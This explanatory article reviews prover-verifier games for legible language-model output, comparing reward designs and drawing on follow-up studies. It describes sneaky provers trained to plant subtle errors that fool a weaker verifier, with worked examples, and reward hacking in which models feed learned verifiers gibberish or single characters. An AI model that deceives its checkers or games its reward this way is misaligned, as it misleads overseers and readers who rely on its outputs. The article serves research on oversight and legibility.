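# How the prover's reward shapes prover-verifier games for legible AI output

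## The game, its training rounds and how legibility was measured

A prover-verifier game trains a strong language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, can judge correctly. This matters because a reader who cannot check the reasoning behind a correct answer cannot tell it from a wrong answer that looks just as good. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested the method on grade-school mathematics and found that the outcome depended heavily on how the prover was rewarded. Rewarding only correct answers produced accurate solutions that people struggled to check, and rewarding only success at convincing the verifier gave no clear gain for human readers. The team also tried two rewards that combined correctness with convincingness. One kept solutions about as easy to check as they had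 been before training and achieved roughly half of the possible gain in accuracy. The other trained so much worse that the team never tested its solutions on people.

The prover writes a worked solution that ends in an answer. The verifier reads the problem and the solution and returns a score for how likely the solution is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this score the solution's convincingness. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family and had light training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. In the main runs, the prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

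The prover is a single model, prompted before each problem to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it must write a correct and convincing solution, and in the sneaky role a wrong but convincing one. The sneaky prompt specifies a "dishonest mode" and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, while keeping the explanation otherwise as detailed and coherent as possible. A solution is role-aligned if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky role provides the verifier with training on wrong solutions designed to look correct, which it would not get from honest mistakes alone.

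The verifier stands in for a human reader. A model is cheaper to consult than a person, and experimenters can vary its size to see how the gap in ability between prover and verifier matters. Legibility is how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and checkability is how well the small verifier can. Kirchner and colleagues trained for checkability and hoped legibility would improve with it, so they also needed human judges to test whether it did.

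### Where the game comes from

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. It is based on interactive proofs, a subject in complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. In the game, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for being right. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth, so their interests conflict only when the right answer is "no".

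In one of Anil and colleagues' toy tasks, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus when there was one, and otherwise the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to look at those coordinates and judge from what it saw there. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier's precision, meaning the share of its "yes" verdicts that were right, stayed at 1.0, and it was still 0.99 when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover had a precision of zero on the same tests.

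They also showed that the game's stable outcomes coincide exactly with the reliable protocols only when the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it sees the question. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing about the right answer. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can adopt a rule that always outputs that question's answer and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, a reliable protocol is one stable outcome, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. The proof assumes that a reliable protocol exists among the strategies available to the players.

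Kirchner and colleagues kept the verifier-first order in their theory but changed the task. Their prover chooses among many possible answers and writes out a full solution, and their verifier judges that solution instead of answering the question. Helpful and sneaky roles replace the single prover that always argues for "yes". This makes the reward a design problem, because it must now reward both the kind of answer the role calls for and a high score from the verifier, and there are many ways to weigh the two.

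### Completeness, soundness and what the theory asks of a reward

Write x for a problem, z for a solution and v(x, z) for the verifier's score, which in the theory runs from 0 to 1. A prover is checkable by a given verifier if two properties hold:

- **Completeness:** on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** on every problem, any incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family gets a score of 0.

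Kirchner and colleagues restricted the game to one model family because they wanted to know whether one can trust a system of a certain size, architecture and training. The verifier therefore has to withstand only that class of system. Neural networks will not meet either property perfectly, so in the experiments they settled for approximations: a helpful prover that is usually right, a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions, and few false acceptances under a limited amount of adversarial training.

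Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes correctness with checkability. Under the definition above, a model that gets some problems wrong is not checkable, even if its proofs are easy to check whenever it is right. Their own version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution if it is correct. The objection seems right as a point about definitions, and it also matters for rewards, because a single prover that must satisfy the original definition has to learn to solve problems and explain its solutions at the same time.

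The theory then puts two conditions on the prover's reward r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 for a role-aligned solution and 0 for any other:

1. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. Any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one, however convincing the misaligned one is.
2. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among role-aligned solutions, the more convincing earns more.

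A reward of 1 + v for aligned solutions and nothing for the rest would satisfy both conditions. Rewarding correctness alone violates the second condition, since the score has no effect, and rewarding convincingness alone violates the first. The conditions don't specify how misaligned solutions should rank relative to each other, or how large the difference in reward between an aligned and a misaligned solution should be.

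Under these conditions, Kirchner and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a verifier and a helpful prover are at a Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold for them. In such an equilibrium, one player commits to the strategy that works best for it, given that the other will then choose its own best reply. Here the verifier commits first and the provers respond. The verifier aims to classify solutions correctly over an even mixture of helpful and sneaky ones.

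Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, where the verifier makes no classification errors on the solutions it receives. The helpful prover must be correct on every problem, because otherwise, by the first condition, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. None of its solutions can score 0, because giving a correct solution 0 would be a verifier error. Now suppose some incorrect solution that nobody has yet produced would score above 0. The sneaky prover would gain by switching to it, by the second condition if its current solution is incorrect and therefore scores 0, and by the first if its current solution is correct. The players would then not be at an equilibrium, so no such solution exists. Conversely, if completeness and soundness hold, the helpful prover already earns the maximum, the sneaky prover can do no better than a rejected incorrect solution, and the verifier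 has no errors left to remove, so the players are at an equilibrium.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, whereas language models are probabilistic and cover only some of those mappings. The proof also needs a verifier that can reach zero error. Kim and Lee, whose proof is similar, explicitly assume that a perfect classifier is available to the verifier. In practice the verifier is deliberately too small to solve the problems alone, and a model of that size may be unable to classify every possible solution correctly. The theorem also does not show how to reach the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues say that they have no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks, and that alternating training can only approximate a local one.

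Proposition 7 of Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) concerns the protocol of Anil and colleagues. In that protocol, the match between equilibria and valid proofs depends on a deterministic verifier that never accepts a false claim. Interactive proofs usually allow some error, and a protocol counts as valid if the rate at which it rejects true claims and the rate at which it accepts false ones sum to less than 1. Under that looser standard, Hammond and Adam-Day argue, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof.

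Their counterexample has four inputs, three strategies for the prover and three rules over which the verifier can randomise. One pairing is valid because it accepts every true claim, and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8 whatever the prover does. It is not an equilibrium, because the prover gains by switching to a strategy that fools the verifier more often. This shows that a valid pairing need not be an equilibrium. The argument that an equilibrium need not be valid is weaker as printed, because the prover in the supposed equilibrium has a better strategy available, which sends the same messages on three inputs and, on the fourth, a message that every rule accepts. The concern behind that argument doesn't depend on the example, though. A verifier that minimises its average loss with a limited choice of rules has an incentive to serve common inputs at the expense of rare ones,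 whereas a valid proof has to work on all of them.

This problem does not affect Theorem 1 in the OpenAI study by Kirchner and colleagues. Hammond and Adam-Day describe the study as using the protocol of Anil and colleagues, and the pattern of messages is the same, with one solution, one verdict and no questions from the verifier. But the theorem uses different losses and a separate sneaky role, and its players are not limited to a few strategies, so an error-free verifier is always available. The trained verifier, however, is limited and makes errors, and its loss is an average. Theorem 1 gives no assurance in that situation, so the two conditions on the reward are better read as reasoned guidance than as a guarantee.

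### One round of training

The problems come from GSM, a public collection of grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems, made using ChatGPT, so that a shortage of data would not obscure the training dynamics. Some synthetic answers may be wrong, but in preliminary checks verifiers trained on synthetic and on real data reached similar accuracy. The team randomly assigned half the training problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so that the two models never train on the same problem. An automatic grader labels every solution correct or incorrect by comparing only its final answer with the known one, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct.

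Each round begins with the verifier. In round 0 its training solutions all come from the base prover, the model as it stands before the game, which writes them after seeing a few worked examples. In later rounds solutions from earlier rounds' provers take the place of some of these. The mixture holds equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover, and the number of solutions per problem stays constant. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, by minimising

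−E[ log σ( (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) · s ) ] + λ · E[ V(x, z)² ]

V is the verifier's score, which can now be any real number instead of one between 0 and 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The sign s is +1 if only z₁ is correct and −1 if only z₂ is. If both are correct or both incorrect, s is 0 and the pair doesn't affect the ranking. The second term keeps scores centred on zero. Without it, adding a constant to all the verifier's scores for a given problem would leave the loss unchanged.

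The verifier's loss formula in Kirchner and colleagues' paper is missing a minus sign in front of the first term, apparently by mistake. A verifier that minimised the formula as printed would learn to rank incorrect solutions above correct ones, but they describe the term as maximising the log-likelihood that correct solutions rank higher. The standard version of this loss, as in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), also has the minus sign. Kirchner and colleagues report that an ordinary loss on single solutions led to much the same overall dynamics, and that they chose the pairwise loss for engineering convenience.

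The prover then trains against the fixed verifier by reinforcement learning, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. For each problem in the prover's half, the training program picks the helpful or sneaky role at random, and the prover writes solutions. Each solution's reward depends on the verifier's score, on whether the solution is role-aligned, or on both. A small penalty limits how far the prover drifts from its starting point. Some runs lasted a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round. Others stopped early, for instance once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones.

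After that, both models go back to their initial weights. Only the verifier's data mixture changes from one round to the next. A trick that fooled the verifier in round 1 is among the labelled examples in round 2, so the sneaky prover has to explore different strategies each time, according to OpenAI's summary. The prover's reward therefore also affects the verifier, because it determines what kind of wrong solutions the sneaky prover writes, and the next verifier has to learn from those solutions. If the reward produces crude or easily recognised wrong solutions, the verifier will learn little about mathematics from them.

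### The tests on people

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by hiring contractors to judge solutions under a time limit. In the main campaign, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. They saw a problem with a suggested solution and marked it correct or incorrect, without scratch paper, a calculator or any other tool, and guessed if time ran out. They were instructed to judge the validity of the whole solution and to be lenient about language. They received no feedback on whether their judgements were right, were paid only for completion, and worked for at most four hours each, which limits both learning and fatigue.

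The solutions answered problems from the GSM test set. They came from the base prover, two points in the training of a prover rewarded only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round under the signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward. SRC is one of the two rewards that combine correctness with convincingness. For each problem, the team took at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover, and assigned them at random so that each contractor saw a balanced set from each stage of training. A contractor who guessed would therefore be right about 50 per cent of the time.

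Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors whose performance they could not distinguish from chance, which raises average accuracy slightly but should not favour one prover over another. They also excluded every problem on which a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The remaining problems are ones the prover solves only some of the time, and this set can change as the prover improves, so the rounds are not compared on quite the same problems. The even split between correct and incorrect solutions also differs from ordinary use, where an accurate model rarely makes errors and a reader may have stopped looking for them.

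In an earlier, much weaker pilot, ten people had one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, starting with round 0. Any change across rounds could therefore come from practice or fatigue as easily as from the solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues call the campaign "potentially flawed". Three of their plots use data from this pilot. One shows that human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. Practice would have raised accuracy, so it cannot explain the fall, but fatigue could. The other two show human accuracy on solutions from a prover whose verifier was the same size and from a prover rewarded only for convincingness.

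The evidence from people is therefore uneven across the four rewards. The main campaign tested correctness alone and the SRC reward, while convincingness alone was tested only in the pilot. The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward had no human test, so any claim about its legibility has to rest on what the verifiers did.

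## Rewarding correctness alone or convincingness alone

### Correctness alone

The simplest reward does not use the verifier. The prover receives 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so the text before the answer affects the reward only by helping the prover reach the correct answer. Only a small penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps that text close to human writing. Kirchner and colleagues kept this penalty at the same strength for every reward they tried.

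When rewarded only for correctness, the prover reached high accuracy on grade-school problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. This reward may have favoured solving a problem more than once because doing so can catch mistakes. Near 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions had reached the maximum length. A solution cut off before its answer receives no reward, but length was not penalized before that point.

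In the main human campaign, contractors judged solutions from the starting model and from the prover at training steps 3,000 and 7,000. They reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably less accurate on the trained prover's solutions and took longer to judge them correctly. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Accuracy fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where readers have the most reason to check the solution.

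Some of the fall may have other causes. The campaign excluded problems that a prover always got right, so the problems remaining for the more accurate prover may have been harder for people too. The team may also have scored human verdicts against the automatic grader's labels, which depend only on the final answer. If so, a contractor who rejected an unreadable derivation with the right answer was counted as mistaken. That is still a failure of legibility, but it differs from accepting a wrong solution, and the reported averages don't separate the two. Neither problem explains why the sample solutions are hard to follow.

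Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier, at a less accurate, more legible checkpoint, but they knew of no principled way to choose one. They also don't report human evaluation results for a correctness-only checkpoint chosen to match the accuracy of a prover trained on a combined reward. The baseline therefore shows what long training on correctness does to legibility, but not the best compromise between accuracy and legibility that such training could achieve.

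### Accuracy and usefulness across open models

Developers now train many reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, largely by rewarding correct final answers. If this reward generally harms legibility, the more accurate of these models might produce working that is harder to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for this pattern in 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They took the traces that ended in a correct answer, cut each one off at every third sentence, and gave each opening part to a much weaker model to continue. A model's transfer utility is roughly how often the weaker model then reached the right answer, averaged over all the cuts.

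Across 36 model-dataset pairs, accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that traces from the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, but their full table is more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81 per cent, came 11th of 12 for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy at 70 per cent, came first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1, with about the same accuracy, came third.

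Part of Kimi-K2-Thinking's lead came from traces that stated the answer before the end, so a weak model could copy it. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only trace openings that did not yet contain the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell to sixth place on mathematics, ninth on science and fourth on logic. DeepSeek-R1 stayed second or third on all three, so a model can be accurate and still write reasoning that a weaker one can use.

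The correlation of −0.39 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools three different datasets. The reasoning models were most accurate on the mathematics problems, where transfer utility was lowest on average, and least accurate on the science questions, where it was highest. The science questions are multiple choice, so a weak model can get some right by guessing. These differences between datasets produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and transfer utility are unrelated within each one. Within each dataset, the values in the study's appendix give rank correlations of about −0.25 for mathematics, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for logic. With only 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

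Continuing a trace is also a different task from checking one, so the team asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct. On mathematics problems with planted errors, transfer utility had a rank correlation of 0.90 with one judge's precision (the share of the traces it flagged that were wrong). On the science questions, no link remained after adjusting for length. The team did not test human readers, who may respond differently to length. Longer traces generally had higher transfer utility, but a weak model can read a long trace in full, while the contractors in the OpenAI study had 45 seconds.

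These results are all correlations across finished models that differ in size, data and training method. Nobody trained the same model with and without a given reward, so the results don't isolate the reward's effect. The correctness-only run by Kirchner and colleagues is better evidence of that effect because it follows one prover through training.

### How a prover exploits a fixed verifier

The convincingness-only reward is the verifier's score, whether or not the answer is correct. A single prover tries to score highly, with no separate helpful and sneaky roles. Known answers affect the prover's training only through the verifier, which learned from labelled solutions. This setup resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which a model learns to maximise the score of another network that predicts people's ratings.

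A higher score goes with a better solution only up to a point. The verifier was trained on a limited sample of solutions and will overrate some that it has never seen. The prover gets as much reward for these as for correct solutions with the same score, and reinforcement learning makes both more common. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. In their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues ended the round when the prover's accuracy on its training problems fell below 0.2. They call the scheme "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

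Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when correctness falls under a fixed verifier. Their verifier simply accepts or rejects, and never rejects a correct solution. Let p be the share of all solutions that it accepts, and q the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. The share of solutions that are correct is then g = p(1 − q), and it changes over training time t at the rate

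dg/dt = (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

Let p be the share of solutions the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Rising acceptance adds accepted correct solutions at the rate (1 − q) · dp/dt, while a shift towards wrong solutions among those accepted removes them at the rate p · dq/dt. When the loss exceeds the gain, the share of solutions that are both accepted and correct falls, but the average reward equals p, so it can still rise. Accepted errors also contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so an exploit that has begun to spread creates more pressure to spread further, other things being equal.

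Moya and colleagues also proved that data from the same verifier cannot, in general, reveal the problem. The record of solutions and verdicts would be the same whether the accepted solutions were right or wrong, so a reliable remedy needs some other information about correctness. To illustrate this, they trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to rewrite strings of digits. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When training also used true labels for about a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2 per cent were correct. They had built the flaw into the checker and shown the model examples of exploiting it, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but not how easily a prover finds flaws in a learned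 verifier.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A rule-based program compared each answer with the known one, and a learned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers that the program rejected. Fine-tuning the verifier had raised the share of correct answers it recognised on a fixed test set from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

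After about 450 training iterations, the reward from this improved verifier rose sharply, while correctness as judged by GPT-4o then fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. It did so even though it was given the known answer, which makes its job easier than in a prover-verifier game. The version without fine-tuning scored worse on the fixed test, but the model did not exploit it during training. In direct tests, however, that version still accepted meaningless symbols 23.6 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was not strong enough to find this weakness. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a model trained to maximise the score it gives.

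They had more success with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning gives the other model more to manipulate. Leaving it out may help, but it can't be a complete defence, because the verifiers in the OpenAI game also return only a score and provers still exploited them.

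### Retraining the verifier each round

As in the rest of the game, Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier each round on labelled solutions from earlier provers. Under this reward, they took these solutions from every saved checkpoint of the prover's training. The labels are based on the known answers, which provide outside information that a fixed verifier's scores cannot.

They repeated the procedure with verifiers whose pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear with each round, though it sometimes came sooner for verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute. With larger verifiers, the prover's accuracy also reached a higher peak before declining. Verifiers with between three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's compute gained most from retraining, while smaller ones and the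 one that matched the prover gained less. Some verifiers eventually withstood a full 8,000 steps of training, but longer training might still have defeated them.

Resistance to this kind of pressure did not always carry over to other kinds. When the team attacked retrained verifiers of two sizes with new provers trained on the SRC and CGC rewards, resistance rose in some cases but not in others. The verifiers did get better at picking out the current prover's correct solutions. In later rounds, when they scored a pool that was half correct and half incorrect, their top-scored solution was more often correct. Retraining seems to have taught them something about correctness itself, along with lessons specific to earlier exploits.

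Human readers showed no significant gain in accuracy over three rounds. This result comes from the flawed pilot, and the choice of solutions also made a gain less likely. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, and verifiers of that size gained relatively little from retraining. The solutions came from the end of each round, when the prover's training accuracy had fallen below 0.2 if the usual stopping rule applied. Solutions from nearer its peak accuracy might have been easier to judge. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack enough evidence that this reward improves legibility. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because they had tuned the mixture of past rounds separately for this reward at the same verifier size.

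A more recent experiment supports the case for retraining on true labels. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) report in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that a frozen learned reward model's score climbed during reinforcement learning while the true reward, measured by execution, fell by 90 per cent. When they refitted the same reward model on a 10 per cent stream of executed outcomes, the true reward stayed at six times the level reached with the frozen model, though only about 60 per cent of the level from which the frozen run had fallen. Refitting on the same number of labels from a language-model judge worked less well, which suggests that the accuracy of the new labels matters as well as the refitting.

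The choice of solutions to label also matters. In a simulated programming task, Reddy M and Karmakar found that 300 labels on the programs a verifier rated highest improved it more than 3,000 labels on random programs. This supports training the verifier on solutions that the prover wrote to get high ratings from it. But on real code with a much weaker verifier, 240 such labels did no better than 720 random ones. They argue that labelling the programs a very weak verifier rates highest provides little information. A similar problem could explain why the smallest verifiers in the OpenAI study gained less from retraining, though neither experiment tests that directly.

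## Two rewards that combine correctness and convincingness

The other two rewards use both the verifier's score and the known answer. The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward takes correctness into account only if a solution scores above its batch average, while the correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward takes the score into account only if the solution is role-aligned.

### Both formulas on one batch

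SRC compares solutions with each other. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the training program calculates their mean score, m. A solution with score V then earns:

- V − m, if V is above m and the solution is role-aligned
- −(V − m), if V is above m and the solution is not role-aligned
- −1, if V is at or below m

CGC looks at each solution separately. A solution earns:

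- V, if it is role-aligned
- −2, if it is not

Kirchner and colleagues set the CGC penalty at −2 because the verifier's scores practically never fall that low.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions with a mean score of 0.6. This invented example uses the same batch for both roles to make the rewards easier to compare, although in real training each role has its own batches.

| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC, helpful | CGC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, sneaky |
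|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.8 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 1.0 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C, correct | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | −1 | −2 |
| D, wrong | −0.4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.4 |

Both rewards put A first in the helpful role and B first in the sneaky role. The important difference is how they score D, a crude wrong answer, when the prover is sneaky. Under CGC, D earns −0.4 and any correct solution earns −2, so a sneaky prover that has been answering correctly gains 1.6 by switching to even a crude wrong answer. Under SRC, D earns −1, the same as the unconvincing correct solution C, so a sneaky prover gains nothing from being wrong unless the wrong solution is also convincing.

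CGC meets both of the theory's conditions on a reward, as long as no score falls to −2. SRC's flat penalty violates both. In the helpful role, the wrong solution B earns more than the correct solution C, although the theory requires every role-aligned solution to earn more than every misaligned one. Also, two role-aligned solutions with below-average scores earn the same reward, even if one is more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately violated the conditions to give convincingness priority over role alignment, and they report that this helped training converge.

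The penalty can even reverse the sneaky prover's incentive. Suppose a verifier gives every correct solution 1 and every wrong one 0, and a batch has two of each. The mean is 0.5, so in the sneaky role the correct solutions earn −0.5 and the wrong ones −1, and SRC would push the prover towards correct answers. If the correct solutions scored 4 instead of 1, they would earn −2 and the wrong ones would still earn −1, so SRC would push the prover towards wrong answers again. The incentive therefore depends on how widely the verifier spreads its scores, and the theory doesn't cover this.

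Later adversarial games differ in how they reward crude errors. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator tries to write wrong reasoning steps that a second model will accept. It earns 1 for an error that the second model accepts, 0 for one it catches and −1 for a correct step. As with CGC, a failed deception therefore earns more than a correct step. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator earns 1 if its wrong step gets past a critic and −1 if the critic catches it, so a crude error earns the minimum. The games also differ in other ways, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of this choice.

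### Training with the SRC reward

Within each round of the main SRC run, solutions in both roles became steadily more convincing. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but fell towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the drop happened because one model plays both roles, so learning to write wrong solutions in one role can damage its performance in the other.

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Both models start afresh each round, so the increase probably came from the verifier learning from the earlier deceptions. According to OpenAI's summary, training ended when the sneaky prover could no longer produce convincing wrong solutions.

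The helpful prover also became more accurate from round to round. Some of this gain may have come from longer training. Each round of the main run lasted until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, which took longer each time. But Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between these rounds and rounds of fixed length. They also saw similar dynamics when they repeated the training with a model that had no special preparation in mathematics, a useful check because the usual starting model had already seen some of the GSM training problems.

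The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. OpenAI's summary gives two of the prover's answers to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. In round 3, it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, but the arithmetic after that is right. A reader can catch the first error by checking the multiplication but has to reread the problem to catch the second.

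To measure this change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. This suggests that the errors were becoming confined to a smaller part of the solution, though GPT-4 could still find them. But crude errors still appeared. One highly rated solution from late in round 3 contains the claims that November has 11 days and that 70 divided by 75 is 16.67.

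In later rounds of the main human campaign, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to judge them correctly. The solutions had been less legible in early rounds, and by the last round they had recovered to about the starting model's legibility, which was higher than the correctness-only prover's.

### Attacks on the trained verifiers

Because the two provers shared weights, training in the helpful role might have caused the sneaky prover's growing difficulty even if the verifier had not improved. To check this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only in the sneaky role and used them to attack verifiers of different sizes from five rounds of SRC training. They rewarded the attackers with SRC, CGC or convincingness alone.

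An SRC or CGC attack counted as successful if 95 per cent of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly on average as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. An attack with the convincingness-only reward counted as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent.

All three kinds of attack generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. Larger verifiers were also harder to attack. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but verifiers with a thousandth of its compute remained vulnerable to the SRC and convincingness-only attacks until round 4.

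The verifiers also became better at judging solutions not written to deceive them. In later rounds, their top-scored solution was more often correct when they chose from a pool of half correct and half incorrect solutions, as also happened under the convincingness-only reward. The even split keeps a more accurate prover from making its verifier look better.

These results are evidence of greater robustness, but they are far from showing soundness against every prover of the same family. The attackers learned by trial and error from the verifier's scores. Kirchner and colleagues did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal workings, and they say a fuller test would include such attacks.

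### Verifiers that were too small or too large

SRC training worked in much the same way for verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside that range, it failed in two ways.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with barely readable solutions. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to define "useful concepts", switches from ages to dollars and concludes that someone paid 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to tell good mathematics from bad however long it trains. If so, trying to earn a high score from it gives the prover little reason to write clearly.

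When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate a verifier's mistakes when the two models are very similar. The only evidence from people on this prover's legibility comes from the flawed pilot.

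Poor tuning could also explain both failures. The team tuned the mixture of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only for verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for the other sizes. Whatever the cause, SRC did not produce legible solutions at every verifier size, so its success in the main run depended on the size gap between prover and verifier as well as on the reward.

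### The legibility tax

The SRC-trained prover was less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee read the results as about 60 per cent accuracy for SRC and 80 per cent for correctness alone. Since the game achieved about half of the gain from training on correctness, these figures imply that the starting model was about 40 per cent accurate.

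The tax may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The SRC-trained prover had no private space for working, so the verifier judged the same text in which the prover solved the problem. The correctness-only prover did not have this constraint. Kirchner and colleagues propose letting one model solve the problem freely and a second rewrite its solution for readers, an approach that Kim and Lee later tried. The choice of checkpoint may also have added to the tax, because the human tests used the helpful prover from the end of each round, after its accuracy had begun to fall.

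Stopping the correctness-only training early might have achieved the same balance without a verifier or a sneaky role, but there was no human test at matching accuracy to check this.

### Training with the CGC reward

Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers with CGC against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Each round lasted until the sneaky prover's accuracy was below 5 per cent and its wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The number of steps this took fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5, whereas it should have risen every round if the verifier were steadily improving.

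Within a round under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, while its convincingness rose more slowly than under SRC. As the worked batch shows, this is likely because a sneaky prover under CGC can collect much of the available reward by giving any wrong answer, and learn to be convincing later.

Kirchner and colleagues think this order of learning spoils the verifier's training data. Most correct solutions in the data come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role. Suppose the sneaky prover starts opening most of its solutions with a certain phrase. The verifier can then classify most of its training examples by looking for the phrase, without learning anything about mathematics. In the next round, a sneaky prover that happens to omit the phrase will easily fool the verifier.

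To measure how different the two roles' solutions had become, the team trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of the prover's training and measured the probability that it would rank a random helpful solution and a random sneaky one in the right order. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model always ranks the pair correctly.

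Under CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. Under SRC, the small model's score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. A model that small probably relies on surface features, so the CGC result fits the explanation well. The SRC verifiers still improved after the first round, so early separation need not ruin training.

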